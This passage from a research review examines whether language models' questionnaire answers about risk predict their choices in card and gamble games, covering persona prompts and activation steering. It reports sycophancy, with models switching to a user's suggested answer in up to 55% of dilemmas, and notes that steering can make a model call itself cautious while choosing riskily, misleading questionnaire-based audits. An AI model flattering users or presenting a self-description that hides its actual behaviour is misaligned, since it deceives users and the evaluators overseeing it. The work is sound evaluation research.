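The card-task result is weak partly because the self-reports did not reproduce well. Models' ratings in the same-session version correlated at only 0.23 with their ratings under matching settings in the separate-session version. The number of cards was moderately stable, at 0.41. The paper calls self-reports consistent on all four tasks, which is fair for honesty, at 0.81, but overstates the consistency for the card task.

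If we treat these two figures as reliabilities, the formula for measurement error gives a ceiling for the separate-session correlation:

√(0.23 × 0.41) ≈ 0.31

Even a perfect underlying relationship would show up as a correlation of about 0.31, so the observed 0.12 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.39, which is moderate. This estimate is rough, because the formula is unreliable at such low values and the two sessions differed in more than random error. Still, a correlation of 0.12 doesn't prove that intentions and card choices are unrelated.

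The correction is little help to someone who wants to use the questionnaire, though, because they have only the unstable answer and not the underlying intention. Averaging many answers would help only if the instability is random.

### How a questionnaire changes the game

The questionnaires also changed how boldly the models played. These are the average numbers of cards turned over:

| What came before the game | Cards |
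|---|---|
| No questionnaire in the conversation | 8.9 |
| Items about a loss-averse strategy | 8.1 |
| Items about a gain-seeking strategy | 18.9 |
| The Big Five Inventory | 13.2 |

Each board in the study had one to three loss cards. Gain cards added 10 to 20 points each, while a loss card wiped out the round's gains and carried a penalty of 50 to 100 points. To maximize expected value, a player should plan to turn over about 13 cards when there is one loss card, about 7 when there are two and about 4 when there are three, so a risk-neutral player would average about 8. Without a questionnaire, the models were close to that average. After rating a gain-seeking strategy, they turned over more than twice as many cards as a risk-neutral player would.

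A page of statements about seeking gains primes the model, making gain-seeking play a more likely continuation even if no sentence tells the model to play that way. Kocielnik and colleagues liken an evaluative question to a weak instruction. The same text can raise both the ratings and the number of cards, producing a correlation without any lasting attitude behind it.

A model might also be staying consistent with its earlier answers. The experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of the questions. A researcher could separate the two by editing the ratings in the transcript before the game begins. If changing a 7 to a 2 changes how the model plays, the model is responding to its recorded answers.

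The result for the Big Five is stranger because its items never mention cards or strategies, but filling it in still raised the average by about four cards. A personality test at the start of a conversation can therefore change the model's later choices, but the trait scores did not predict in which runs the model would take more risk. Kocielnik's team suggest that answering questions about itself puts traits and values into the model's context, and that the model then draws on them.

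The clearest example of priming involves sycophancy. Each model answered 52 moral dilemmas and then saw a user suggest the opposite answer. On average, the models switched to the user's answer in 0% of the dilemmas after questionnaire items about independent judgment, 43% after items about deferring when uncertain, and 55% with no questionnaire in the conversation. An evaluator who asked a model about its independence and then tested it in the same conversation would greatly underestimate how often it switches in other conversations.

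In the honesty test, a model rated its confidence in its answers to 30 general-knowledge questions, then rated it again after seeing the answers. Most of the link remained when separate sessions were used. The card task falls between these cases, and its link was weak to begin with.

One further analysis looks more favorable for the card task. For each combination of settings, the researchers subtracted the intention rating for the loss-averse strategy from the rating for the gain-seeking one, and did the same with the cards. The two differences correlated at 0.46. A habit of choosing high numbers can't explain this, because subtraction removes it. But the analysis covers only the same-session runs, where priming is strongest. It also pools all 11 models, so the correlation may partly reflect that some models go along with a suggested strategy more than others, both in their ratings and in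 their play.

### Whether these studies could have found a link

#### Runs that differ only by chance

A stable trait should barely change when a researcher changes the random seed. If a model's attitude to risk is stable, its scores differ between runs only by noise, and there is no reason to expect the noise in a questionnaire to correlate with the noise in a card game. The correlation across runs could therefore be zero even if the model's average self-report describes its play perfectly.

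The Big Five results fit this objection closely. When Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the inventory under the same combination of settings, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.01 for openness to 0.10 for neuroticism, so a high score in one run barely predicted a high score in the next. Differences that unstable could hardly correlate with choices in a card game. *The Personality Illusion* varied the same settings, so the same doubt applies to its near-chance results.

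The planned-behavior items are less open to this objection. Their scores vary with the strategy in the question and, to some extent, with the system prompt, so the differences between runs are not just noise. Assigning characters to the models also creates differences that last between sessions, but it barely changed the card-task correlation.

#### The strong links for other behaviors

In the method's defense, it found strong correlations elsewhere, so it can detect more than zeros. For honesty, the correlation was still 0.53 across sessions. For the implicit bias test, it was −0.59 in the same session and −0.66 in separate ones, meaning that stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers.

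The reply has some force, but the averages make the links look more widespread than they are. To average correlations, the researchers first convert each one with Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

This increases correlations near 1 the most. A correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.55, while 0.97 becomes 2.09. For honesty in separate sessions, three models had correlations of 0.86, 0.95 and 0.97, and seven had 0.15 or less. Those three would produce an average of 0.44 even if every other model had a correlation of zero.

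The strong correlations also come largely from the difference between the two strategies. In the same-session plots for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, the points form two clusters, one per strategy, instead of a gradual slope. The card task was the only one in which ratings correlated with behavior in the expected direction among runs with the same strategy. This correlation is weaker, but it looks more like what a questionnaire is supposed to measure.

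The method can detect a strong link in some models, so the weak average on the card task is not simply a failure of the procedure. But this doesn't show that strong links are normal for any behavior.

#### Broad questions and forced answers

The Big Five's failure to predict models' choices is, on its own, weak evidence about language models, since broad traits also predict single acts weakly in people. People's questionnaire answers do show some correspondence with behavior that is closer to everyday life. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared questionnaires on values and personality with responses to realistic scenarios. People tended to identify with responses that matched their questionnaire profiles. In eight language models, questionnaire profiles differed from profiles based on how likely the models were to generate each response. The direction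 of the difference varied between models, so no single correction would work for all of them.

The answer options also matter. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between pairs of them. They compared each ranking with the priorities the model showed in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could answer "depends" or "equal" when comparing values, their rankings agreed much better with their choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, because the ranking now left out comparisons on which the model had no firm preference.

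When Mahajan and colleagues allowed the same neutral answers in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models. These models chose an action so rarely that there was little to rank.

The study was about values, not risk, but the planned-behavior questionnaire may have the same problem. It doesn't let the model decline, so some ratings may not reflect any intention. An option to decline might make the remaining ratings more informative, but it would leave no prediction for the models that decline. The game should still force a choice, since an agent with a budget has to do something with it.

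### Comparing models with one another

When choosing between models, it matters whether differences in their average answers predict differences in their average choices, and there is less evidence on this. In the same data from Kocielnik's team, as in the invented table, neuroticism had no relationship with card choices within models, but models with higher average neuroticism turned over fewer cards. The standardized coefficient was 0.63 in the expected direction, with a confidence interval from 0.21 to 1.05.

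The neuroticism finding comes from one of eight such comparisons for the Big Five. The only other significant result, between openness and implicit bias, was in the opposite direction from the one expected. With only 11 models, a single unusual one can change the result. The neuroticism finding should be tested on new models before anyone uses it.

Intention had a smaller coefficient across models, 0.24, in the same session. For separate sessions, Kocielnik and colleagues report a coefficient of exactly zero between the items on perceived control and the card task, probably because of how the task was scored. In those sessions the model plays with no strategy mentioned, and the same cards apparently count for one strategy and against the other. Each model's two scores then average to the same value however it plays, so there is no difference between models to predict. Correlating the ratings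 with the raw number of cards would be a fairer test.

The number of available models limits all such comparisons. With 11 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found only weak agreement between self-reports and human ratings of behavior, and even with 25 models its estimates were uncertain by 0.35 to 0.45 in each direction. Detecting a correlation of 0.1, the level seen in people, would take about 780 models, and many of those would not be independent cases because they would be closely related and trained on similar data.

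In the planned-behavior study, the models' average attitude ratings also varied too little to explain much of the large difference in how many cards they turned over. The ratings clustered around 5.7 to 5.8 out of 7.

#### DOSPERT and gambles

Studies that directly correlate DOSPERT or sensation-seeking scores with choices in lottery or balloon games across a large set of models are hard to find. The steering study by Kocielnik and colleagues used DOSPERT and both games, but it covered only four models and tested how each measure responds to an internal change. Wang and colleagues gave their trained models DOSPERT and a four-option lottery, but these were all versions of one base model, so the results show more about the effects of training than about how unrelated models compare.

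The study that comes closest to a positive result uses a much simpler self-report. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) asked 30 models whether they were risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, then how much of $10 they would put into an investment with an even chance of doubling or becoming worthless. The investment gains nothing on average, so a risk-averse investor should invest nothing, a risk-loving one should invest all $10, and a risk-neutral one has no reason to prefer any amount.

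Models that called themselves more risk-loving invested significantly more. The relationship held when Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the sums by 10 and by 50.

This is better evidence for self-reports than anything in the card-task studies, and the difference has three plausible explanations. The question and the task are both about financial risk, so the comparison doesn't rely on answers about skydiving or talkativeness carrying over to money. An investment with even odds also requires less arithmetic than a board of cards. Finally, the 30 models varied widely in their attitudes, which makes any link easier to detect.

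The result may not extend to questions that don't mention risk, or to newer models. A model can use the meaning of "risk-averse" to answer a question about investing without behaving that way when nobody mentions risk. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier, and several newer ones are close to risk-neutral when the odds are stated. If two current models both describe themselves as risk-neutral, a buyer can't tell from that label which of them will stake more.

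## What personality prompts change

Correlations between a model's answers and its choices depend on existing differences between runs or between models. A trait prompt deliberately creates a difference by giving the model a personality or character before it answers or acts. For example, telling a model to be adventurous may lead it both to describe itself as bolder and to make riskier choices. If only the description changes, a developer who checks the prompt by asking the model about itself will be misled about how it acts.

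Researchers have found both outcomes. The result seems to depend heavily on how the prompt is worded and how the model is asked to choose.

### From adjectives to orders

Some prompts only sketch a character, while others come close to telling the model what to choose. These shortened examples come from the studies below:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Mentions risk | Names the task |
|---|---|---|---|
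| Character | a makeup artist who writes honest reviews | no | no |
| Trait adjectives | disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented | no | no |
| Risky habits | someone who happily bets a large sum on one hand of cards | yes | no |
| Stated intention | I intend to follow a gain-seeking strategy in the card task | yes | yes |
| Direct order | take maximum risks and flip as many cards as possible | yes | yes |

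*The Personality Illusion* used the same adjectives in three prompt templates. One tells the model that it is a character with these qualities, another asks for responses that match a first-person description, and the third tells the model to adopt an identity and keep strictly to it.

Prompts can also vary the strength of their adjectives. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) set each Big Five trait on a scale from 1 to 9. Levels 1 to 3 use one set of adjectives and levels 5 to 9 use their opposites, with adverbs such as "extremely" setting the strength. For example, a prompt for low conscientiousness includes the description "very messy, very irresponsible, very lazy".

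### Prompts that changed the answers but not the cards

*The Personality Illusion* gave its 12 models a self-regulation persona built from adjectives such as "disciplined" and "focused". The persona clearly showed in their questionnaire answers. Because better self-regulation goes with less risk-taking in people, the researchers also expected models with the persona to turn over fewer cards. However, the number of cards turned over did not indicate whether a model had the persona, whichever frame the researchers used.

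For this result, the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict from a run's scores whether the run had the persona. This reverses the usual analysis, which would estimate how many cards the persona adds or removes.

The coefficient for self-reported self-regulation was between about 2.2 and 2.9, depending on the frame, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of a persona run by about 9 to 18. The coefficients for the card task ranged from −0.14 to 0.20, multiplying the odds by only 0.87 to 1.22, and none was statistically significant.

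This method can miss changes in behavior because it fits one card coefficient to all 12 models. If the persona made six models turn over four more cards and the other six four fewer, the coefficient would be close to zero even though every model had changed its play. The researchers controlled for which model produced each run, but that only adjusts for some models taking more risks to begin with.

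The coefficient is also a poor guide to how much a persona changes the number of cards. The researchers standardized the scores, so it reflects the shift relative to how widely card counts vary between runs. If card counts follow a bell curve with the same spread in both conditions, a persona that adds one card when the standard deviation is one card gets the same coefficient as a persona that adds five cards when the standard deviation is five.

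The questionnaire and card coefficients also don't measure quite the same thing. The questionnaire regression included six trait scores at once, so each coefficient compares runs with equal scores on the other five traits. Agreeableness scores could therefore have risen and still produced a negative coefficient, if they rose less than one would expect in runs with such high conscientiousness. This means the agreeableness coefficient, which was between −1.1 and −1.8, doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the persona made models describe themselves as less agreeable.

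Even with these problems, the regression would probably have detected a sizeable shift shared by all the models. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a coefficient of 0.20 corresponds to a shared shift of no more than a fifth of a standard deviation. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that a disciplined character doesn't make models in general more cautious, but weak evidence about any particular model. Its data are public, so the persona's effect on card counts could be estimated separately for each model, which would give better evidence about individual models.

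The persona may also have had little bearing on the game. The card prompt sets the goal of maximizing total points, so a disciplined, goal-oriented player should turn over whatever number of cards earns the most points, which could be more or fewer than before.

#### Thirty characters

In their planned-behavior study, Kocielnik and colleagues used fuller character descriptions. They selected 30 with varied backgrounds, occupations and personalities, and had each model complete the self-reports and the behavioral tasks as each character. They wanted to see whether a fixed identity would restore the agreement between self-reports and behavior that most models lost when the two were collected in separate sessions.

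Giving the models characters did not restore agreement across sessions in any of the 11 models, though only nine lacked it to begin with. The other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, already showed agreement without a character, and the characters weakened it. Averaged over the four tasks, the correlation fell from 0.65 to about 0.40 for Haiku and from 0.66 to about 0.51 for Llama.

Self-reports were steadier when the models played characters. The correlation between a model's ratings in the two kinds of session rose in 75% of the combinations of model and task, with an average change of +0.14 across all combinations. But the researchers fixed the temperature at 0.2 for the characters, while the runs without them used temperatures up to 0.9. A lower temperature makes sampling less random and answers steadier whatever character the model is playing, so the characters may not explain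 the whole increase. The characters made the ratings more varied in only half of the combinations.

This experiment shows that giving a model a stable identity is not enough to make its questionnaire answers predict its choices. It provides little evidence about whether a bold character takes more risks, because the researchers chose the characters for their variety, not their attitude to risk. A makeup artist has no obvious reason to turn over fewer cards than a software developer.

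### Prompts that changed choices

Hartley and colleagues found clearer effects when they asked seven models to price 56 gambles. For each gamble, a model gave the lowest sure amount it would accept instead, or the largest sure loss if the gamble lost money on average. The researchers repeated the procedure 15 times and fitted prospect theory to the prices. They focused on openness because earlier research had found it to be the Big Five trait most closely associated with risk-taking in people.

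The version of prospect theory used here has separate exponents for gains and losses. A gain exponent above 1 means the model seeks risk when it stands to gain, while a loss exponent above 1 means it avoids risk when it stands to lose. In people, higher openness goes with more risk-taking for gains and less for losses, so a model that follows the human pattern should show positive correlations between openness and the exponents in both columns. An asterisk marks a significant result.

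| Model | Openness level and gain exponent | Openness level and loss exponent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52* | 0.44* |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.41* | 0.46* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | −0.34* |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.33* | −0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.51* | −0.32* |

The personality prompts changed prices in most of the models, but only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet followed the human pattern. Prompting for a more open personality made the two Gemini models more cautious about gains. Hartley and colleagues suggest that smaller models lose the human pattern when developers train them from larger ones. That could explain the results for GPT-4o mini and Haiku, but not for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the larger of the two Gemini models.

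These correlations measure how consistently the exponent rose with the openness level, not how much it rose. GPT-4o's exponent never rose enough to make the model risk-seeking for gains. An earlier version of *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* reported a correlation of 0.63 for GPT-4o's gains and estimated that the exponent rose by 0.039 per level, or about 0.3 from level 1 to level 9.

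To see what this means for a choice, suppose the exponent rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and probabilities are not distorted. The certainty equivalent of an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing then rises from

20 × 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 6.3 tokens

to

20 × 0.5^(1/0.9) ≈ 9.3 tokens

A change of three tokens is large, but both amounts are below the gamble's expected value of 10. Without a trait prompt, GPT-4o's exponent for gains was 0.99, almost exactly risk-neutral. The openness prompts made it cautious to different degrees but did not make it risk-seeking. Claude 3 Sonnet went from risk-averse at low openness to risk-seeking at high openness.

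The earlier version also found that the effect reversed in GPT-4 Turbo, whose exponent for gains fell by 0.096 per level. The later version also has a negative correlation, but it is small and not significant. The way the scale is built may explain the reversal. From level 1 to 3 and from level 5 to 9, GPT-4 Turbo's prices mostly moved as they would in people. The pattern broke between levels 3 and 5, where the prompt replaces adjectives with their opposites, such as "socially conservative" with "socially progressive". GPT-4 Turbo apparently responded as expected to changes in an adjective's strength, but not to the switch to its opposite.

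The study is strong evidence that trait prompts can affect risky choices, but it doesn't show whether they affect self-reports more. Hartley and colleagues checked that the prompts changed questionnaire answers as intended, but only for one trait, openness, and one model, GPT-4o.

#### Personas that are about risk

A persona that describes an attitude to risk can change choices much more. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had copies of Llama 3.3 70B forage at one of nine locations. Higher-numbered locations offer more food but a greater chance of being caught by a predator, which the player has to learn from experience. Each persona stated an attitude to risk and an intention to seek or avoid it.

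| Persona | Average location | Trials ending in capture | Average reward per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 3.11 | 14.5% | 7.70 |
| None | 4.26 | 23.8% | 11.62 |
| Neutral | 4.45 | 26.6% | 12.09 |
| Risk-seeking | 7.18 | 58.1% | 14.68 |

People who played the same game averaged 4.94. The two extreme personas moved Llama well away from that average in opposite directions, and with the cautious one it earned about a third less than it did without a persona. Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the 12 models in *The Personality Illusion*, so the lack of a clear effect there does not mean its choices never respond to a persona.

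The size of the effect partly reflects how Okada and colleagues selected the prompts. They wrote eight variants and kept three that produced clearly different behavior. This selection suits a study of how bold and cautious agents compromise, but a developer who writes one persona without testing it may get a smaller effect.

### Gender, age and wealth

When a prompt specifies demographics but not personality, a model may infer a personality from what it has learned about the group. On DOSPERT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave riskier answers as a man than as a woman. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which demographic details and role-play shifted a model's preferences.

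Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested whether such personas produce the expected choices. In the first test, they described a person to two models and asked whether that person was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse investor. Both models tended to call men risk-loving and women risk-averse, and they called older people risk-loving less often than younger people. Economists have found similar average differences in real people.

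Because the question is about somebody else, the answer is a forecast, not a self-report. It shows that the models have learned the stereotype, but they have more difficulty acting on it consistently. Their decisions fitted the personas reasonably well in simple personal situations but less well in more complex economic tasks. Demographic labels are therefore linked more strongly to risk labels than to choices, a gap similar to the one between self-reports and behavior. Neither link is very desirable for users, because an average difference between men and women is a poor reason to recommend a different portfolio to a particular woman.

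Wealth personas had a much larger effect in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), in which GPT-4.1 played slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The poor persona's sessions lasted 34 times as long as the rich one's. But the rich persona had $10,000 and was told to preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk, while the poor one had $50 and was told to take calculated risks to improve its finances. Because the budget and instructions changed along with the persona's wealth label, the result can't show what GPT-4.1 associates with poverty.

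The paper argues that the poor persona went further than its instruction, since GPT-4.1 labeled its own strategy as risk-seeking in 85% of rounds. The label agrees with the decision to play, but the model produced both in the same reply, so they are likely to match even if the model has no lasting attitude toward risk.

### The same text on both measures

These studies are hard to compare because they use different prompts, models and tasks. In an appendix to their steering study, Kocielnik and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same four small open-weight models seven kinds of prompt, each with a bold and a cautious version. They measured how far switching between the versions moved each model's choices and its answers to DOSPERT and the Big Five Inventory.

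If *b* is the movement in choices and *s* the movement in self-reports, the behavioral share is

b / (|b| + |s|)

A share of 0.5 means that choices and self-reports moved equally on the study's scale. If choices move by 1 and self-reports by 3, the share is 0.25. A negative share would mean the prompt moved choices in the wrong direction.

| Prompt | Median share | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
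| Intention for the balloon task | 0.61 | 0.18 to 0.70 |
| Intention for the card task | 0.56 | 0.09 to 0.76 |
| Order for the balloon task | 0.52 | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| Order for the card task | 0.36 | 0.19 to 0.52 |
| Risky habits | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.34 |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.23 |
| Big Five profile | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.44 |

The median ratio of the change in choices to the change in self-reports was 0.51 for prompts that name the task and 0.15 for prompts that describe a person. Mentioning risk in the description made surprisingly little difference. Describing someone who happily bets on a hand of cards did only slightly better than listing adjectives unrelated to risk.

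The exact shares depend on the scales, because a change in a questionnaire rating has no natural equivalent in number of cards. A share of 0.5 therefore does not mean that a prompt affects questionnaire answers and game choices equally in practice. Comparisons between prompts are more reliable, because every prompt was tested with the same questionnaires and the same two games.

None of the shares was negative. The descriptions of a person moved choices in the intended direction in all 12 combinations of prompt and model. This suggests that trait prompts usually have a small effect on behavior that a noisy experiment could easily miss. The claim that they change only what a model says is too strong, at least for prompts that clearly bear on risk.

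The stronger prompts are harder to interpret. A model that turns over many cards after an order to flip as many as possible may only be obeying the order, which would work just as well on a board with no loss cards, where turning over every card carries no risk. The intention prompts are more interesting because they name a strategy without suggesting a number, and their median shares were higher than those of the orders. Okada's personas also stated an intention, which may be part of why they worked so well.

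In three of the four models, telling the model to flip as many or as few cards as possible shifted its questionnaire answers more than its choices, on the study's scale. A developer who tests such an instruction with a questionnaire might therefore overestimate its effect on the model's choices.

When prompting an agent to be cautious, it is safer to describe the decision as well as the character. An instruction never to stake more than 5% of the balance on one bet leaves less to interpretation than an instruction to be prudent, but it doesn't affect how the agent treats a risky file deletion. A trait prompt is supposed to cover both, but the evidence that its effects carry over from one kind of decision to another is weak.

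### Why the experiments disagree

In both studies, the persona was in the model's context when it made its choices. *The Personality Illusion* put the persona at the top of the card prompt, and Hartley's team put theirs in the system prompt. A missing persona therefore can't explain the results of either study.

The wording of the task is a more plausible explanation. Hartley's prompt asks for the least money "that you would accept", which is a matter of taste, so any amount can be a sensible answer. The card prompt sets a goal of maximizing points, which leaves much less room for taste. Researchers could test this explanation by removing only the goal from the card prompt.

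Hartley's prompt also told models to think step by step, and they gave a reason before their price. A model playing a conventional, unadventurous person can write that such a person would prefer certainty, and this sentence affects the price it gives. *The Personality Illusion* required a single number with no explanation, and the steering study read its results from the probabilities of possible answers, so neither left room for reasoning. The chance to reason first may explain the different results, but the studies differ in so many other ways that this is a guess.

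A prompt may also change little because the model already behaves as the prompt asks. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the Thinking and Feeling contrast from the Myers-Briggs personality test. A Thinking prompt, which emphasizes logic and consistency, cut the share of Feeling answers on a questionnaire by 33 to 54 percentage points in three small models.

The same prompt barely changed the ordinary Llama 3.2 3B's choices in one of the study's tasks, in which the model picks between machines it has tried more or less often. It chose the less-tried machine in 74.3% of cases without the prompt and 78.6% with it. The prompt had a much larger effect on a copy that the researchers had trained towards Feeling, raising the share from 31.3% to 66.3%.

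#### The pull of expected value

When the odds are stated, a model can calculate an answer, which can weaken the persona's effect. Llama's foraging game didn't state the odds, so there was no such answer for a persona to override. In Hartley's study, GPT-4o was given the odds, and its prices for gains never rose above the risk-neutral level.

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the influence of the calculation directly by adding the expected payoffs, which the models could have worked out themselves, to otherwise identical gambles. This changed 82.5% of choices in a Llama 3.1 8B trained towards Thinking, which favors logic, and 50% in one trained towards Feeling. A personality may therefore affect risky choices partly by changing how much weight a model gives to arithmetic.

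Trait prompts may have little influence on models that calculate reliably. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models' choices almost exactly follow expected value. None of the trait-prompt experiments above tested a reasoning model released in 2026. The steering study did include a reasoning version of Ministral 3, whose choices responded much more to prompts that named the task than to descriptions of a person. But the researchers read its answers before it could reason, so the result doesn't show whether trait prompts influence a model that reasons first.

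Newer models may still respond to personality prompts, because in the token experiments described earlier, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 became much more cautious when the prompt gave them a person's preferences to consider. A persona might work the same way if the model treats it as a description of whose preferences count. GPT-5.6 Sol might ignore a persona, since it chose the same way for every recipient.

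## Changing the model from inside: steering and fine-tuning

Trait prompts are an imperfect test because a model may interpret "be bold" as a character description in a questionnaire but as an instruction to turn over cards in a game. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the model internally. Activation steering does this temporarily, while the model runs, and fine-tuning does it permanently, by training the model on more examples. Researchers can then test whether a single internal change affects both what the model says about risk and what it chooses.

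### How steering works

For every token, each layer of a language model passes on a list of numbers called activations, with about 4,000 entries in a model with 8 billion parameters. To make a steering direction, researchers usually run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as descriptions of bold people and of cautious people. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other.

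Suppose the list has only two entries, and the averages are (3, 1) for the bold prompts and (1, 1) for the cautious ones. The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to a length of one. If the model's activations normally vary along this direction with a standard deviation of 0.5, a dose of 1 adds (0.5, 0) at every token and a dose of −1 subtracts it. The effect of the direction is the difference between the model's answers at the two doses.

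Researchers can steer a model in the same direction and at the same strength in two separate conversations, one containing the questionnaire and the other the game. Steering adds no instruction that the model could interpret differently in each. If steering changes only the questionnaire answers, prompt wording is a less likely explanation for the gap between the model's statements and its choices.

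### Which pushes change statements and which change choices

Kocielnik and colleagues ran this test in their October 2026 steering study, using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. They built steering directions in nine ways. These included two based on task instructions, such as an order to flip as many cards as possible, three based on descriptions of people who take or avoid risks, and two based on Big Five profiles that never mention risk.

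The other two methods used the model's own choices, with no description of boldness or caution. The researchers showed the model a set of card boards, ranked the boards by how many cards it tended to turn over, and built a direction from the difference between its activations on the high-ranked and low-ranked boards. They did the same for the balloon task.

Steering in any direction disturbs a model somewhat, so the team also steered each model in eight random directions. They measured effects in standard deviations of the random directions' effects, and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average in the intended direction. They pooled each result over 20 conditions, which varied how they built the steering direction, which layers they steered, and which unrelated role, such as makeup artist, the system prompt assigned.

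| Source of the direction | Median effect on choices | Median effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on DOSPERT |

Directions built from trait descriptions, with or without any mention of risk, passed the threshold in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. Directions built from the model's own choices changed behavior in all 16 combinations but hardly affected self-reports. Task instructions changed choices in 11 of 16 combinations and self-reports in 24 of 32.

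The median effect of one own-choice direction on the card task was 0.85 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of turning over more than half the deck by e^0.85, or about 2.3. If the chance was 20% when the model was steered toward caution, it would be about 37% when steered toward boldness. The log-odds effect does not convert directly into a number of cards.

The figure of 33.4 for DOSPERT is the least reliable in the table. On the other measures, models that responded strongly to random directions also responded strongly to the constructed ones, so dividing one response by the other made the models comparable. This relationship did not hold on DOSPERT, and the division increased the differences between models.

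#### Weak pushes

A trait-based direction might fail to change choices because it is too weak. The same descriptions changed choices slightly when Kocielnik and colleagues used them as prompts, and a prompt typically had 11 times as much effect as steering at the standard dose.

The researchers therefore repeated the experiment at up to eight times the standard dose. The average effect of trait-based directions on choices never exceeded 1.3 units. A few individual combinations passed the threshold at high doses, but some had the opposite of the intended effect. For example, three directions meant to make Qwen bolder made it more cautious with cards. The dose experiment makes weak steering a less likely explanation, although trait-based steering remained much weaker than a prompt even at the highest dose.

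#### What the model's own choices contain

The directions that change behavior most may represent how favorable a board is rather than an attitude to risk. A model probably turns over more cards on boards with fewer loss cards or larger gains, so the difference between its high-ranked and low-ranked boards may partly represent this favorability. Adding that direction could make a dangerous board seem favorable. The model would then turn over more cards without becoming more willing to take risks, and there would be no reason to expect its self-description to change.

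This would also fit the finding that a direction built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. Comparing boards that had the same payoffs and odds, but on which the model chose more or fewer cards, would better isolate its attitude to risk.

The self-report directions had more in common. Removing everything that the risk descriptions shared with the task instructions and Big Five profiles left only 7% of the descriptions' effect on questionnaires. This resembles the human results from Basel and Berlin, where questionnaires shared a general factor and choice tasks mostly did not. A model may draw on something like a general image of a bold person when it answers questionnaires, while its choices depend more on the particular game.

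### Boldness or large numbers

Task instructions seem to be the exception, because they changed both statements and choices. But an order to take maximum risks by flipping many cards is also, more simply, an order to choose a large number.

Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 more directions to capture such cues. One contrasted "always turn over many cards" with "always turn over few cards". Another contrasted large and small numbers as answers to everyday questions, such as how many copies to print. Others captured the format of a rating scale or agreement with questionnaire statements.

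They then subtracted the part of each steering direction that lay along these cues. For example, if a direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the cue for large numbers is (1, 0), removing the cue leaves (0, 0.6). This let them check how much of the original effect remained.

After this removal, task instructions kept 32% of their effect on choices (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%) and about 65% of their effect on self-reports. The remaining effect on choices never passed the random-direction threshold, even at eight times the standard dose. Directions from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect on choices.

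The cue about turning over many cards, which mentions neither risk nor reward, had a larger effect on the card task (2.9 in log-odds) than the order to take maximum risks (1.9).

This is good evidence that the instructions worked largely by changing the size of the number. However, turning over many cards is also how a player takes risks in this game, so removing the cue may remove part of a genuine risk-taking strategy along with the shortcut, as Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge. Asking how many cards to leave face down would separate the two better.

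### Directions at right angles

The researchers also found that the directions that changed statements were nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to those that changed choices, so moving a model's activations along one barely moves them along the other.

Researchers usually measure the similarity of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Kocielnik and colleagues took the directions that changed choices and removed the components that lay along the self-report directions. The directions still had 92% to 97% of their effect on choices, so that effect depended little on pushing the model to describe itself as bold.

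Orthogonality alone is weak evidence for two separate dispositions. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of only about 0.01, so they are nearly orthogonal by default. Directions that have the same effect can also be nearly orthogonal. Kocielnik and colleagues cite an earlier search that found more than 800 orthogonal directions that all made a model write code. In their own experiment, task instructions and the model's own choices both changed behavior through largely separate directions. The stronger evidence is that some directions changed statements without changing choices, and others did the reverse.

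Separate directions can also depend on the same later computation. The researchers tested this by removing sets of directions from the model's activations at every layer while it answered. Removing the own-choice directions reduced the effect of task instructions on self-reports to 29% of its original size. Statements and choices are therefore not completely independent inside these models, though the researchers do not explain this link.

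In all four models, the team could usually combine steering directions to shift statements about risk and actual choices the same way or opposite ways. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it describe itself as more cautious while making riskier choices, which would mislead an auditor who relied on the questionnaire.

These results come from small models and from the probabilities of single answers, which poorly predict how a model plays the balloon task. The relation between stated attitude and choices might be different in an agent that sees the result of each action and revises its plan.

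### Directions from gambles and everyday scenarios

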